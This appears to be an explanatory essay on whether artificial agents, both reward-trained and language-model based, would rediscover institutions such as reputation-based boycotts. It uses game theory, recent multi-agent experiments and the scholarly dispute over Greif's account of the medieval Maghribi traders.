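# Would societies of artificial agents rediscover institutions that sustain cooperation?

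## Why cooperation fails and what an institution adds

Economists and political scientists use the word "institutions" for the lasting rules and expectations that shape how members of a group deal with one another. Some institutions help people cooperate when each has a reason not to. When a ruler's courts and police provide this help, economists call it public order. Historians have also described private order, in which the parties enforce their bargains themselves: merchant coalitions that shunned cheats, private courts that kept records of their judgments, and communities that governed their own fisheries and pastures. Researchers can now put artificial agents in comparable situations and test whether they arrive at similar arrangements.

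All of these arise from a social dilemma, in which each party gains by not cooperating, though all would be better off if all cooperated.

### A single meeting

The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, had a pair of colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in 1950. The story of two prisoners, each of whom can go free by confessing against the other, came afterwards from Albert Tucker, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) recounts. Two traders who exchange parcels by post would serve as well. Each can send good wares (cooperate) or rubbish (defect). In the version that Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, put to language models, cooperating costs a player one unit and gives the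 other player two. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Either way, A earns one unit more by defecting. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. A can make this choice from its own payoffs alone, without knowing B's character or intentions. A promise beforehand doesn't change the payoffs, so defecting still earns more. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither party gains by switching alone.

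In most trade one side moves first, and a failure to cooperate is then easier to overlook because nobody is actually cheated. *A Primer in Game Theory* gives an example in which the first player can either decline to deal or trust the second. If the first player declines, it gets 0.5 and the second gets nothing. If it trusts the second player, the second can honour the deal, which gives each of them 1, or cheat, which gives the second 2 and the first 0. The second player would cheat, so the first player, foreseeing this, declines a deal that would have left both better off.

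### Meeting again

The situation changes if the two players expect to meet again. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next dealing counts relative to the present one. It can reflect impatience or the chance that there will be a next dealing; the mathematics is the same. Suppose each player follows a strategy called "grim", which is to cooperate until the other cheats and then never cooperate again.

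A player who keeps cooperating gets 2 in every meeting. A player who cheats gets 3 once and 1 in every meeting after that. Give the present meeting the weight 1 − δ and all later meetings together the weight δ, so that the weights add up to one. Cooperation then pays if

2 ≥ 3(1 − δ) + δ,

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2. If the chance of another meeting is at least one in two, neither player gains by cheating. The threshold moves with the temptation: were cheating to bring 4 instead of 3, δ would have to reach 2/3. The threat is also believable, since once both players have started defecting neither can do better by relenting alone.

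Cooperation depends a good deal on the players not knowing which meeting will be the last. If they know, both will defect in that meeting because they have no future cooperation to protect. They then have no reason to cooperate in the meeting before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier meeting, back to the first. People rarely behave this way in experiments. Flood and Dresher's colleagues did not, and the mathematician John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, attributed this to the difficulty of reasoning backwards through a hundred moves. An artificial agent might not have that difficulty.

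### Possible, but not assured

The calculation above shows that cooperation can last once it exists. The folk theorem generalises this result in a way that ought to lower expectations of cooperation. It shows that if the players are patient enough, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, provided each player gets on average more than it could guarantee itself alone. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, there is an equilibrium for every frequency of cooperation, from none of the players' meetings to all of them.

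Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, whatever the value of δ, because a player who cooperates with a permanent defector loses one unit now and gains nothing later. Which equilibrium two players reach depends on what they expect of each other. Suppose each player can either play grim or always defect, and one believes that the other will play grim with probability p. With the payoffs above, grim is the better choice only if p is at least (1 − δ)/δ. At δ = 0.9, this minimum is one-ninth. At δ = 0.6, which is still above the threshold for cooperation, it is two-thirds. If both players believe the probability is below the minimum, both will defect and so confirm each other's doubts.

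Simulations of selection give similar results. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated populations of simple strategies using replicator dynamics, a model of selection in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. In their 1992 runs, which the encyclopedia entry summarises, most populations ended in unconditional defection. The outcome changed when the starting population included a strategy very close to "tit for tat", which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. A year later they allowed a wider class of strategies and added random newcomers every hundred generations, and 90 per cent of runs settled into steady cooperation after ten million generations. Cooperation emerged without anyone planning it, but only when the modellers had included suitable strategies.

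In *Institutions*, North (1991) describes economic history as mostly a story of economies that failed to develop rules favourable to growth, and argues that simple forms of exchange do not necessarily give way to better ones. His example is the suq, the bazaar of North Africa and the Middle East, which has persisted for thousands of years with no organised source of price information and only partly standardised weights and measures. Everyone there would probably gain from better information, but each trader makes money by knowing more than the other party to the deal.

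### What the two-player game leaves out

In the repeated game, the same two players meet every time, each sees exactly what the other did, and the modeller has labelled one of the moves "defect". Larger groups have none of these advantages. North observes that cooperation is hard to sustain when players do not meet repeatedly, when they lack information about one another, or when there are many of them. *Institutions: Rules or Equilibria?* (Greif and Kingston, 2011) lists what must be in place before a threat of punishment can deter anyone, and an institution supplies three of these requirements.

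One reason cooperation fails is that people may not know who has cheated. If A cheats B and next deals with C, the threat of retaliation works only if C finds out. Greif and Kingston describe a 1992 model by the economist Michihiro Kandori in which strangers meet at random but still cooperate, because every player carries a label showing roughly whether that player is a cheat. The model assumes that something outside it keeps the labels reliable. That is a large assumption, since in real life somebody has to gather the information and pass it on, and may be lazy or lie.

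Players also need a reason to punish. In the two-player game, punishing requires no sacrifice, because defecting is the best reply to a player who will defect for ever. But a merchant who turns away a known cheat may be giving up a profitable deal for the benefit of merchants he will never meet. He would prefer to let others do it, which makes him a second-order free rider, a party that cooperates but leaves punishing cheats to others. Greif and Kingston find that even good empirical work can leave the motive for punishing unexplained. A study of Vietnamese firms found that they shared information about cheats and refused to deal with them, but did not examine why a firm would go to the trouble.

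Traders must still agree on what counts as cheating. If a cargo arrives late, wet or a tenth short, those who are to punish together must reach the same judgment about whether the sender cheated. Mistakes make this harder. When two players both use tit for tat and either occasionally makes the wrong move by accident, each slip sets off a long run of retaliation. Over a long game, their average payoff falls to what they would get by tossing coins to choose their moves, which with the payoffs above is 1.5 instead of 2. A shared understanding of which lapses to excuse would therefore help, but it is not obvious where a group would get one.

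Even a group that could close all three gaps must first set up the arrangement. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom 1990), which concerns people who share a fishery, forest or irrigation system, discusses the political scientist Robert Bates's argument that new rules benefit everyone, including those who did nothing to create them, so each person has an incentive to leave the work to others. Setting up an institution is therefore itself a social dilemma. Ostrom replies that, in practice, some groups have managed it and others have not, and that theory had no coherent explanation of the difference.

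### What counts as an institution

Institutions fill these gaps, but scholars disagree about how to define them. North defines them as "humanly devised constraints that structure political, economic and social interaction", or the rules of the game. These include constitutions and property law as well as taboos and customs. Avner Greif defines an institution as a system of beliefs, norms and expectations that together produce a regular pattern of behaviour. Each person takes the system as given, though it consists only of what they all do and expect. Ostrom defines institutions as sets of working rules, meaning rules "actually used, monitored, and enforced". Most people affected by a working rule must know of it and expect others to monitor and punish breaches.

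Greif and Kingston illustrate the difference with Massachusetts highways, where the legal speed limit is 65 miles an hour. Police sometimes stop cars doing 85 but never stop cars doing 68. On North's account, 65 is the formal rule, some unwritten rule must explain what the police actually do, and enforcement is a separate subject. Ostrom would focus on the limit that drivers and police observe in practice. Greif would regard that limit as only a description, and would try to explain why drivers expect the police to act as they do and why the police keep doing it. He and Kingston complain that writers who treat institutions as rules count enforcement as a cost without asking what motivates the enforcers. The complaint fits North better than Ostrom's 1990 book, where one of the central puzzles is why people monitor their neighbours.

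These accounts can be reconciled. *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* argues that the rule-based and equilibrium-based views each fall short alone but work well together. Greif and Kingston also regard them as complements, since a rule helps people know which of many possible equilibria to expect, and people follow the rule because of what they expect of one another. An institution can then be defined as a lasting rule or expectation, shared by a group and backed by consequences, that shapes how the group's members behave.

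Consequences for breaking a rule distinguish institutions from habits and conventions. A habit is one party's own regularity, such as a fisherman always going out at dawn, and doesn't depend on anyone else expecting it. A convention does depend on others, but it holds without sanctions, meaning penalties imposed on a party for breaking a rule. For example, when everyone else drives on the right, a driver has no reason to drive on the left, though the left would work equally well if everyone switched. Greif and Kingston would count even this as an institution, since it enforces itself. But drivers have no temptation to break the convention, so agents that learned to keep to one side of a road would have solved a much easier problem than the prisoner's dilemma. Hodgson (2006), in *What Are Institutions?*, warns against the related mistake of ascribing features of one type of institution, particularly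 self-organisation, to institutions in general.

### Two kinds of artificial agent

The experiments on artificial agents use two kinds of agent. One is the reward-trained agent, which starts without knowledge of human society and learns by reinforcement learning from numerical reward. The experimenter decides what the agent can observe, which actions it can take and what score follows. The agent acts more or less at random at first, and a learning algorithm makes the actions that led to higher scores more likely. Tewolde and colleagues note from earlier research that two such agents, each learning on its own, tend towards defection in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. They do so because defecting scores one unit higher whatever the other agent does.

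A language-model agent acts through a large language model trained on human text. The experimenter describes a situation in words, and the model replies with a choice and often its reasons. Tewolde and colleagues tested six models on the prisoner's dilemma and three other social dilemmas, and every model defected throughout the unmodified games. When the researchers changed the games so that cooperation could be in a player's interest, the models mostly explained their choices, at least in part, by their own payoffs and by equilibrium play. These terms are common in game theory textbooks, which the models were presumably trained on. Models do not always behave this way, though. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which earlier models were more forgiving than people in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

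Both kinds of agent defect in a single meeting, but they reach defection in different ways, and the difference matters a great deal for any claim of rediscovery. The text that language models learn from is full of guilds, courts, fines and boycotts, so a group of language-model agents that starts boycotting cheats may be applying something it has read. A reward-trained agent cannot do that, but it can use whatever the experimenter has built into its world. If that world includes an action for fining other agents, the agent can find a use for fines without having invented them. In both cases one has to separate what was supplied from what the agents found, by checking the training text for language models and the environment for reward-trained agents.

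Human influence can also come in through the other players. Researchers have trained small neural networks and other adjustable strategies to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against an online library of some 230 strategies, nearly all of them written by people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, one of the trained networks would have beaten tit for tat in either of the computer tournaments that tit for tat won around 1980. The strategies that did well across many different groupings tended to cooperate about as often as the average strategy around them. An agent trained this way learns how much to cooperate from opponents that people designed, even though it has read nothing about human society.

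## What would count as rediscovering an institution

Almost any regular behaviour can look like an institution from outside. If a dozen agents take turns on a shared machine, an observer may call this a norm, though the agents may only be following an instruction, or may stop the next day. A claim of rediscovery should therefore pass four tests. They follow from the definition of an institution and from its purpose of sustaining cooperation:

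- Origin: nobody gave the agents the rule.
- Persistence: the rule outlasts the occasion on which it arose.
- Consequences: the agents themselves attach consequences to keeping or breaking the rule.
- Removal: cooperation falls when the experimenter takes the rule away.

Researchers often use a weaker standard. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding agents that bargain over a shared computer, requires only origin and persistence. It leaves open whether the agents' rules improve results and whether agents would punish a defector.

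An experiment can pass some of these tests and fail others. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) had reward-trained agents forage for berries, some of which had a delayed poisonous effect. Eating the poisonous berries was taboo, and agents learned both to punish offenders and to comply. They learned this faster and more stably when a second taboo covered a harmless berry. The agents learned the enforcement, which counts towards the consequences test, but the experimenters wrote both taboos. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's (2024) *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, by contrast, agents inferred norms by watching one another, came to share norms where none had existed, and maintained them as the population changed, all without sanctions. The study explains how newcomers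 learn what a rule is, but leaves open why an agent that would gain by breaking the rule should keep it.

The removal test takes the most work, because it means rerunning the experiment without the rule. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, using a simulated common-pool resource, a stock that regrows but that the group can exhaust. In runs with simple programmed agents, they switched off punishment at the fifteenth step, and the agents depleted the stock faster. With language-model agents, they removed a vote on a group norm and information about how other agents were faring, separately and together. In runs that stopped at 50 rounds, groups with neither lasted 16.2 rounds on average before the stock collapsed or an agent starved. Information alone raised the average to only 17.6 rounds, while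 the vote alone raised it to 27.1. The benefit of voting varied by model. With the vote alone, groups running GPT-4o lasted 16.7 rounds, and groups running the other two models averaged 32.3.

Removing an institution would sometimes increase cooperation. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, gave groups of four agents 20 points each per round to keep or put into a common pool, with or without the option of paying to reduce another agent's points. This option raised contributions in the human experiment used for comparison, but it lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine language models that allowed a comparison. Agents used the option in a median of 97 per cent of runs, so an observer who watched only their conduct would have seen a group enforcing its norms.

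### How much the experimenter supplies

The origin test seldom has a yes-or-no answer, because every experimenter supplies something. It helps to place experiments on a scale:

| What the experimenter supplies | What the agents still have to find |
|---|---|
| A finished institution | How to behave under it |
| A menu of institutions | Which one to adopt |
| Building blocks, such as a punishing action or a vote | What to use them for, and when |
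| Only memory and communication | The rule and a way to enforce it |

Gupta and colleagues let agents punish each other at a cost, and had every agent propose a norm and vote on the proposals at the end of each round. They also gave each agent a starting belief, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations". The agents contributed the wording of the norm and decided how hard to fish under it, but the idea that a group should agree on a norm at all came from the researchers.

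Choosing an institution from a menu is much easier for agents than inventing one. If an experimenter offers two versions of a game, one with fines and one without, and the agents move to the version with fines, they have discovered that they do better with fines, but they did not have to think of fines themselves. A single experiment can also involve two levels of discovery, since Köster and colleagues supplied finished rules but left the agents to learn how to enforce them.

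Even an experimenter who supplies only memory and communication must still decide who meets whom, who moves first and what each agent can see. In *Artificial Institutions* (2026), Chupilkin measured how much such choices matter. Four buyers valued a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best outcome is three trades with a total gain of 120. Chupilkin kept the values, costs, instructions and models fixed and changed only the rules of exchange:

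| Rule of exchange | Share of possible gains realised |
|---|---|
| Call market: sealed bids and asks, matched centrally | 88.6% |
| Continuous double auction: agents arrive in turn and accept or post offers | 71.5% |
| Sellers post prices | 66.5% |
| Buyers post prices | 66.2% |
| Random pairs bargain | 56.4% |

The rules also determined how buyers and sellers split the gains. Buyers took 83.7 per cent when sellers posted prices and 14.3 per cent when buyers posted them. Which model performed best depended on the rules too. Gemini 2.5 Flash realised all the possible gains in the call market but only 35.2 per cent in the double auction, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better in the double auction than in the call market. A researcher who had run only the call market might have credited Gemini's trading skill for a result that was mostly due to the matching rule.

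This experiment was small, with one set of values and costs and markets that ran for five periods, and this kind of trade is not a social dilemma. Even so, it shows why anyone who reports that agents "developed" cooperation in a single setting needs to vary that setting. Until they do, they can't tell how much of the result is due to the agents.

### Agents that agreed on a name

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a well-known case of language-model agents arriving at a shared convention through a naming game. The researchers repeatedly paired 24 agents at random and had each pick a name from a list of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw the results of its own last five encounters, and the prompt did not mention a wider population.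 With three of the four models tested, the whole population had settled on one letter by the fifteenth round. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer.

The populations also developed preferences that individual agents lacked. Offered only Q and M, a Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is no detectable preference. By its third encounter the figure was 56.3 per cent, because agents responded differently to histories that were identical except that Q and M were swapped. The preference then reinforced itself. A committed group that always used the other letter could overturn an established convention, but the group had to make up between 2 and 67 per cent of the population, depending on the model and the letter.

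This result meets only some of the four tests. Nobody told the agents which letter to use, although the payoffs rewarded matching, and the letter lasted once they had settled on it. But no agent punished another. The 50-point loss came from the experimenters' payoffs and fell on both agents alike. There was also nothing to enforce, since both agents always wanted to match. The removal test doesn't apply, because no agent was giving up a gain in order to cooperate. The result is a convention, like driving on the right, and Flint Ashery and colleagues call it one.

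The result may still matter for institutions, which need a shared idea of what counts as cheating. These agents agreed on a label without a leader, but none of them had a stake in which label they settled on. When cargo arrives late, the sender and the buyer would each prefer a definition of "late" that favours them.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the agents discovered even the convention. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled anything in social science. Most models identified it as a coordination game and answered correctly that the best move after a match is to repeat it; fewer predicted that everyone would converge. The agents might therefore have been reproducing research in their training data, and the results alone could not rule this out. Barrie and Törnberg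 also object that the simulation's code narrows an agent's options to the last matched word, which builds in a bias towards agreement.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, defend the narrowing as a standard part of the naming game. They argue more convincingly that an agent can know the game without knowing which letter will win. All the models they asked also assumed they were facing a single partner, and recommended sticking rigidly to the first successful letter. That would have prevented general agreement, since different pairs begin with different letters. The argument is persuasive about how the population settled on a letter, but it does not rule out that each agent's readiness to repeat a match came partly from its training data.

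Bin Tareaf's control suggests that both sides are partly right. In a similar game with small models, every agent at first saw the same names in the same order. With five of the models, all of the first twenty encounters were matches on the first name in the list, which looked like a memorised script. Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own shuffled list. Those five models now needed 75 to 129 encounters to converge, up from 50, the fewest that the measure could detect, but they still all ended on the same name. The agents converged partly because they shared a preference for one label, which is unsurprising among copies of one model, and partly because they adjusted to one another.

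### Invention and recall

The problem is worse for cooperation, because there the literature does supply answers. Language models have presumably been trained on the work of Ostrom, Greif and Robert Axelrod, the political scientist who ran the tournaments that tit for tat won. A model that recognises a game could be recalling the answer, but asking whether it recognises the game isn't enough to tell, because Bin Tareaf found that recognition did not predict how models played.

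One way to check for memorisation is to disguise the game. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which answered textbook games perfectly. When they gave it unnamed tables of random payoffs, it came close to equilibrium in 34 per cent of games where each player had two possible moves and 2 per cent of games where each had five. It did worse when shown solved examples. These were games of pure conflict, with no scope for cooperation, but they show that success on a famous game may reflect memory alone.

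Success on a disguised game is harder to interpret. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), models played noughts and crosses about as well under reworded rules as under the original ones, and their written reasoning shows that they often recognised the game. Barrie and Törnberg expected this and suggested inventing a wholly new game. Gupta and colleagues took a middle course by giving their agents no table of payoffs, so the agents had to infer the effects of fishing and punishing from what happened. But the prompts still described a lake and its fish, one of the most familiar scenes in this literature.

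A better test is to change the payoffs so that the remembered answer is wrong. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a division of 100 points and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that refusing gave the second player 40 points, which means they should refuse anything less. Only one of twelve models used that threshold, and it was the only one trained to reason. Another, Qwen3-32B, refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which is roughly the threshold people use in the ordinary game. In a repeated game where cooperating was always the better move, the same model always cooperated for nine rounds and then defected in 32 per cent of final rounds. Defecting at the end makes sense in a prisoner's dilemma, but here it only lost points. This is hard to explain except as recall. All twelve models were small enough to run on one consumer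 graphics card, so larger ones may do better.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), however, reports that models competed well in repeated prisoner's dilemma tournaments, each with a recognisable style, even though they could not have learned in advance from published research which strategy would win. This is fair evidence that the models reason about when to cooperate, but weaker evidence about where their strategies come from.

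Reward-trained agents avoid the difficulty because they are not trained on human writing. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026), agents learned from reward alone both how to judge others and how to act on those judgments. Reputation norms and cooperation emerged together. But the researchers designed the method around reputation, so on the scale of supply the study belongs with those that provide the building blocks.

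Whether language-model agents recall an institution or invent it matters little for predicting what they will do in a familiar setting, because a boycott deters a cheat either way. It matters more in a setting unlike those in the books, where agents may copy the form of an institution and miss the conditions that made it work. It matters a great deal for the claim that any self-interested agents would arrive at such institutions, because a recalled institution is copied from the human case and adds no independent evidence.

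People also borrow institutions. The Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the medieval Mediterranean, used partnership forms from their Muslim neighbours. Barrie and Törnberg themselves cite research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach equilibrium in coordination games, and call this a human form of data leakage. If borrowed institutions didn't count, few human ones would. But copying a form of contract doesn't give a merchant a reason to honour it. His group has to supply that reason, and the tests of persistence, consequences and removal check whether it has. It is therefore sensible to judge whether a group has made an institution work separately from whether it invented the institution. Language-model agents could make an institution work without having invented it.

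### Whether the agents form a society

Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, set a different standard, for the group itself. They require four properties, and argue that no existing system fully has them:

- Individualised objectives: each agent pursues its own or its user's interests, even against the others. A planner, a coder and a reviewer working on one program do not qualify.
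- Rules and governance: the host platform limits what agents may do and see, settles conflicts and sets penalties.
- Autonomy: the agents make their own decisions. Trading programs that execute fixed strategies form, at most, a society of the firms that own them.
- Scale and complexity: many agents deal with one another over a long period.

Lee and colleagues find the naming game weak on objectives and scale, partly because it involved only two competing conventions. This understates its scale, since the main runs offered ten names and other runs went up to 26 names or 200 agents. They are right about objectives, because agents that all want to match have no conflict for an institution to resolve.

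Lee and colleagues require a society to have governance, which fits badly with the origin test because a platform that settles disputes and penalises violations already supplies much of the institution. They would not count agents without such a platform as a society, yet a rule that arose among those agents would be the most convincing rediscovery. Scale also matters, because two agents could pass all four tests with a rule for taking turns but would never need a way to warn strangers about a cheat.

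## Merchant coalitions and shared reputation

The Maghribi traders had to warn one another about cheats over distances that a letter could take months to cover. Their forebears had left the region around Baghdad in the tenth century, mainly for Tunisia, and by the eleventh century they traded from Spain to Constantinople. A merchant in Fustat (Old Cairo) who wanted to sell pepper in Palermo could sail with it or send it to an agent there. The agent could then report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference.

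Courts were of limited help. Months after the sale, a judge in Fustat could not establish what the pepper had sold for, how large a bribe the agent had paid at the port or whether thieves had really robbed his warehouse. In 1095 an agent reported that he had lost 50 of the 70 dinars he had received. The merchant was certain that the agent had cheated him, but had no grounds to sue under Jewish law. *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (Greif, 1989) cites estimates of living costs by which 50 dinars would have supported a middle-class family for well over a year. A merchant who expects to be cheated without legal remedy will not send the pepper, so both he and the agent lose the gains from trade.

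### How the coalition worked

Most of what historians know about these traders comes from the Cairo Geniza, a room in a Fustat synagogue where people left old writings that might contain the name of God, along with business letters, contracts and accounts. The historian Moshe Gil has published 818 of these business documents, mostly traders' letters from the eleventh century. Greif concluded from the letters that the traders had formed a coalition whose members hired only each other as agents and refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member until he paid compensation. If a cheat traded on his own account, members could cheat him without damaging their own reputations. Most Maghribis worked as both merchants and agents, so an agent who cheated put his own capital at risk.

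The merchants did all this without officials. They wrote to their associates constantly about prices and ships, and included news of people's conduct. Agents did important business in front of other members, whom they then named as witnesses in their reports. When a merchant's instructions did not cover a case, the traders judged the agent by customs that Greif, in *Institutions and the Path to the Modern Economy* (2006), calls the merchants' law. This law gave them a shared standard for what counted as cheating, though historians know little about its content. It could also make agents timid. One refused to act without written instructions because he feared people would say he had exceeded his orders.

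### Why a merchant would join a boycott

A boycott is vulnerable to second-order free riders, who leave the punishing to others. *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (Greif, 1993) models a boycott that is in each merchant's own interest to join.

In the model there are more agents than merchants. Each period, a merchant offers an agent a wage, W. The agent can be honest and receive W, or cheat and take a larger sum, α, in which case the merchant dismisses him. Even an honest agent loses his job with probability τ each period, because trade shifts to another port or the merchant goes bankrupt. An agent without a job earns an outside wage until another merchant hires him, and his chance of being hired may depend on whether he has cheated. The model also assumes that everyone lives forever. Greif defends this by pointing out that sons followed their fathers into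 the trade and that people held relatives responsible for one another's dealings.

An agent will be honest if the value of keeping his post is at least as large as α plus whatever he can expect afterwards as a known cheat. The merchant therefore pays the lowest wage that satisfies this condition, which depends on six things:

| If this rises | The wage needed for honesty | Because |
|---|---|---|
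| Discount factor, δ | Falls | Future wages count for more |
| Outside wage | Rises | Dismissal hurts less |
| Gain from cheating, α | Rises | The temptation is greater |
| An honest agent's chance of rehire | Falls | A good name is worth more |
| A cheat's chance of rehire | Rises | A bad name costs less |
| Chance of losing the post anyway, τ | Rises, unless honest agents find new posts at once | Honesty secures less future work |

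Suppose that an agent can steal 100, that δ is 0.9, that τ is 0.2 and that the outside wage is zero. Suppose too that honest agents always find a new post at once and known cheats never do. An honest agent then earns W in every period, which is worth W/(1 − 0.9), or 10W, in total. Cheating brings 100 and nothing afterwards. He is honest if

10W ≥ 100, so W must be at least 10.

Now suppose one merchant considers breaking the boycott and hiring a known cheat. If the cheat behaves well, he has a 0.8 chance of keeping this post for another period, but once he loses it nobody else will take him. The post is worth W/(1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or W/0.28. He is honest if

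W/0.28 ≥ 100, so W must be at least 28.

The cheat costs 18 more per period than an honest agent, so the merchant turns him away. Greif deliberately leaves character out of the calculation. The cheat is by nature no more dishonest than anyone else, but the merchant would have to pay him more to keep him honest because he has less to lose.

The result depends on what merchants expect of each other. If they did not share news, and a cheat found his next post as easily as an honest agent, keeping an agent honest would take a wage of 100, the whole amount he could steal, which no merchant in the model would pay. A merchant also has no reason to start a boycott that he expects others to ignore, because the cheat's job prospects would be as good as an honest agent's. As with the folk theorem, the model shows that a boycott can sustain itself, but not that a group will begin one.

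The result also depends on honest agents sometimes losing their posts through bad luck. If they never did (τ = 0), a cheat who found one merchant willing to hire him would have a post for life. He would cost 10, like everyone else, and the merchant would have no reason to prefer an honest man. The model also assumes that replacing an agent costs nothing. A merchant who needed a particular man, perhaps because no one else knew the buyers in some port, might gain more than 18 by hiring him despite his record.

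Merchants also need a reason to keep checking on their agents. If the threat works, nobody cheats, and a merchant who pays to check is wasting his money. But if merchants stop checking, agents will start to cheat. Greif answers that the Maghribis got their information for almost nothing, since it came with letters they were writing anyway.

The same reasoning explains why members would hire one another even without a rule against hiring outsiders. An outsider has little prospect of further work from the group and little to fear from its boycott, so he needs a higher wage to stay honest. Greif uses this to explain why there is no evidence that the Maghribis used Italian Jews as agents, even though the Maghribis thought trade with Christian Europe was very profitable. The coalition made some trade possible, but it probably also kept its members out of other profitable trade.

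### The disputed letters

A model can show that such a coalition was possible, but Greif's evidence that one existed came mainly from a handful of letters. Edwards and Ogilvie (2008) re-examined those letters in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital* and concluded that none of his examples shows a coalition. Greif (2012) answered them case by case in *The Maghribi traders*.

The most important letter is from Abun ben Zedaka, a trader in Jerusalem, who wrote to a correspondent in Alexandria in 1055. People were accusing him of taking a Maghribi's money, and he complained that he heard about it wherever he went. Greif had written that merchants as far away as Sicily broke off relations with Abun. Edwards and Ogilvie had the letter translated in full and found that it mentioned no merchant in Sicily. The only person who seemed to have cut him off was Naharay ben Nissim, a leading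 trader in Fustat, and Abun was doing business with Naharay again within four years. They also argued that Abun's enemies had accused him in a court of law. Greif replies that the word translated as "court" is *majlis*, which can mean any place where people gather. That is a good answer, but his answer about Sicily is weaker, since he argues only that the correspondent, whose family lived in Palermo, probably passed the news on.

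The dispute over the case of Samhun ben Da'ud, a Tunisian trader, is about how many people have to know about an offence. Samhun asked his associate in Fustat to pay creditors there, but the associate held back the money, and the creditors' angry letters damaged Samhun's name at home in Qayrawan. Edwards and Ogilvie object that the news reached only two towns. Greif answers that these were the two most important Maghribi trading centres, and that merchants only have to be able to find out about an agent before they hire him. That seems right in theory, but it describes a looser arrangement than a boycott by the whole group.

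In a third letter, a merchant in Palermo defends an agent whom Naharay had accused, and writes that the conflict worries everyone. Greif takes this to mean that the other merchants would have had to shun the agent even if they thought him innocent. Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that the merchants were worried because the agent was their local representative, who handled storage and payments for absent traders. In 2012 Greif called this a mistranslation and said the text describes the man as a respected elder, but his own 2006 book translates the same passage as "our representative". The letter is weak evidence for either side.

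In the fourth case, Khalluf ben Musa, also in Palermo, sold his partner's load of pepper for 133 quarter-dinars because he feared that waiting longer would look suspicious. The night before the ships sailed, buyers arrived and he sold his own load for 140 to 142. He shared the gain with his partner, although he was about to end their dealings. Greif infers that he was protecting his reputation with other traders, while Edwards and Ogilvie think he wanted to part from a difficult partner without trouble. Khalluf wrote that he expected his reward from God. He also wrote that he would never have entered the partnership if he had listened to what people said, so he had evidently ignored bad reports.

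Greif's best case is probably the fifth, from about 1040. A merchant in Fustat accused Yahya, an agent in Tunisia, of failing to hand over the proceeds of a sale. Yahya reported that people turned hostile and that those who owed him money withheld it, so third parties were penalising him. The accuser had also gone to court several times, and in his latest appeal he threatened to publicise Yahya's conduct to Jewish communities "in east and west". He seems to have used the court partly to spread the news. A community leader reassured Yahya that the accuser had a record of making false claims. Accusers had reputations to lose too, which would have discouraged some false accusations.

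### Courts and outsiders

Edwards and Ogilvie also argue that the traders did not need a coalition because they could rely on the legal system. Gil concluded that their business associations were generally based on a deed drawn up by a court. Merchants had Jewish courts certify their accounts and letters, recorded debts before Muslim judges, and sometimes had soldiers sent to make a debtor pay.

Greif accepts that the traders used courts, but denies that courts kept distant agents honest. He counts at most four disputes over agency between Maghribis in all the sources that Edwards and Ogilvie cite, none of which went before a Muslim court. Greif (2008), in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders*, found that legal activity makes up less than one per cent of the documents' content. About three-quarters of agency relations were "formal friendships", in which two traders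 served each other without pay and the law gave them the least protection.

Edwards and Ogilvie later argued that papers from Muslim courts, written in Arabic script, were less likely to end up in the Geniza. Greif replies that many papers in Arabic script, including legal ones, did survive there. The more basic problem is that counting lawsuits can't settle the question. As Greif points out, a court may hear few cases either because people fear it or because they think it useless. Similarly, five disputed examples of boycotts could mean that boycotts were rare, or that the threat usually worked.

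The formal friendships are better evidence because they show what traders chose before anything went wrong. Most traders preferred an arrangement that courts could do little to enforce, so they must have been relying on something else. They could still have been relying on the value of the friendship itself, which needs only two people.

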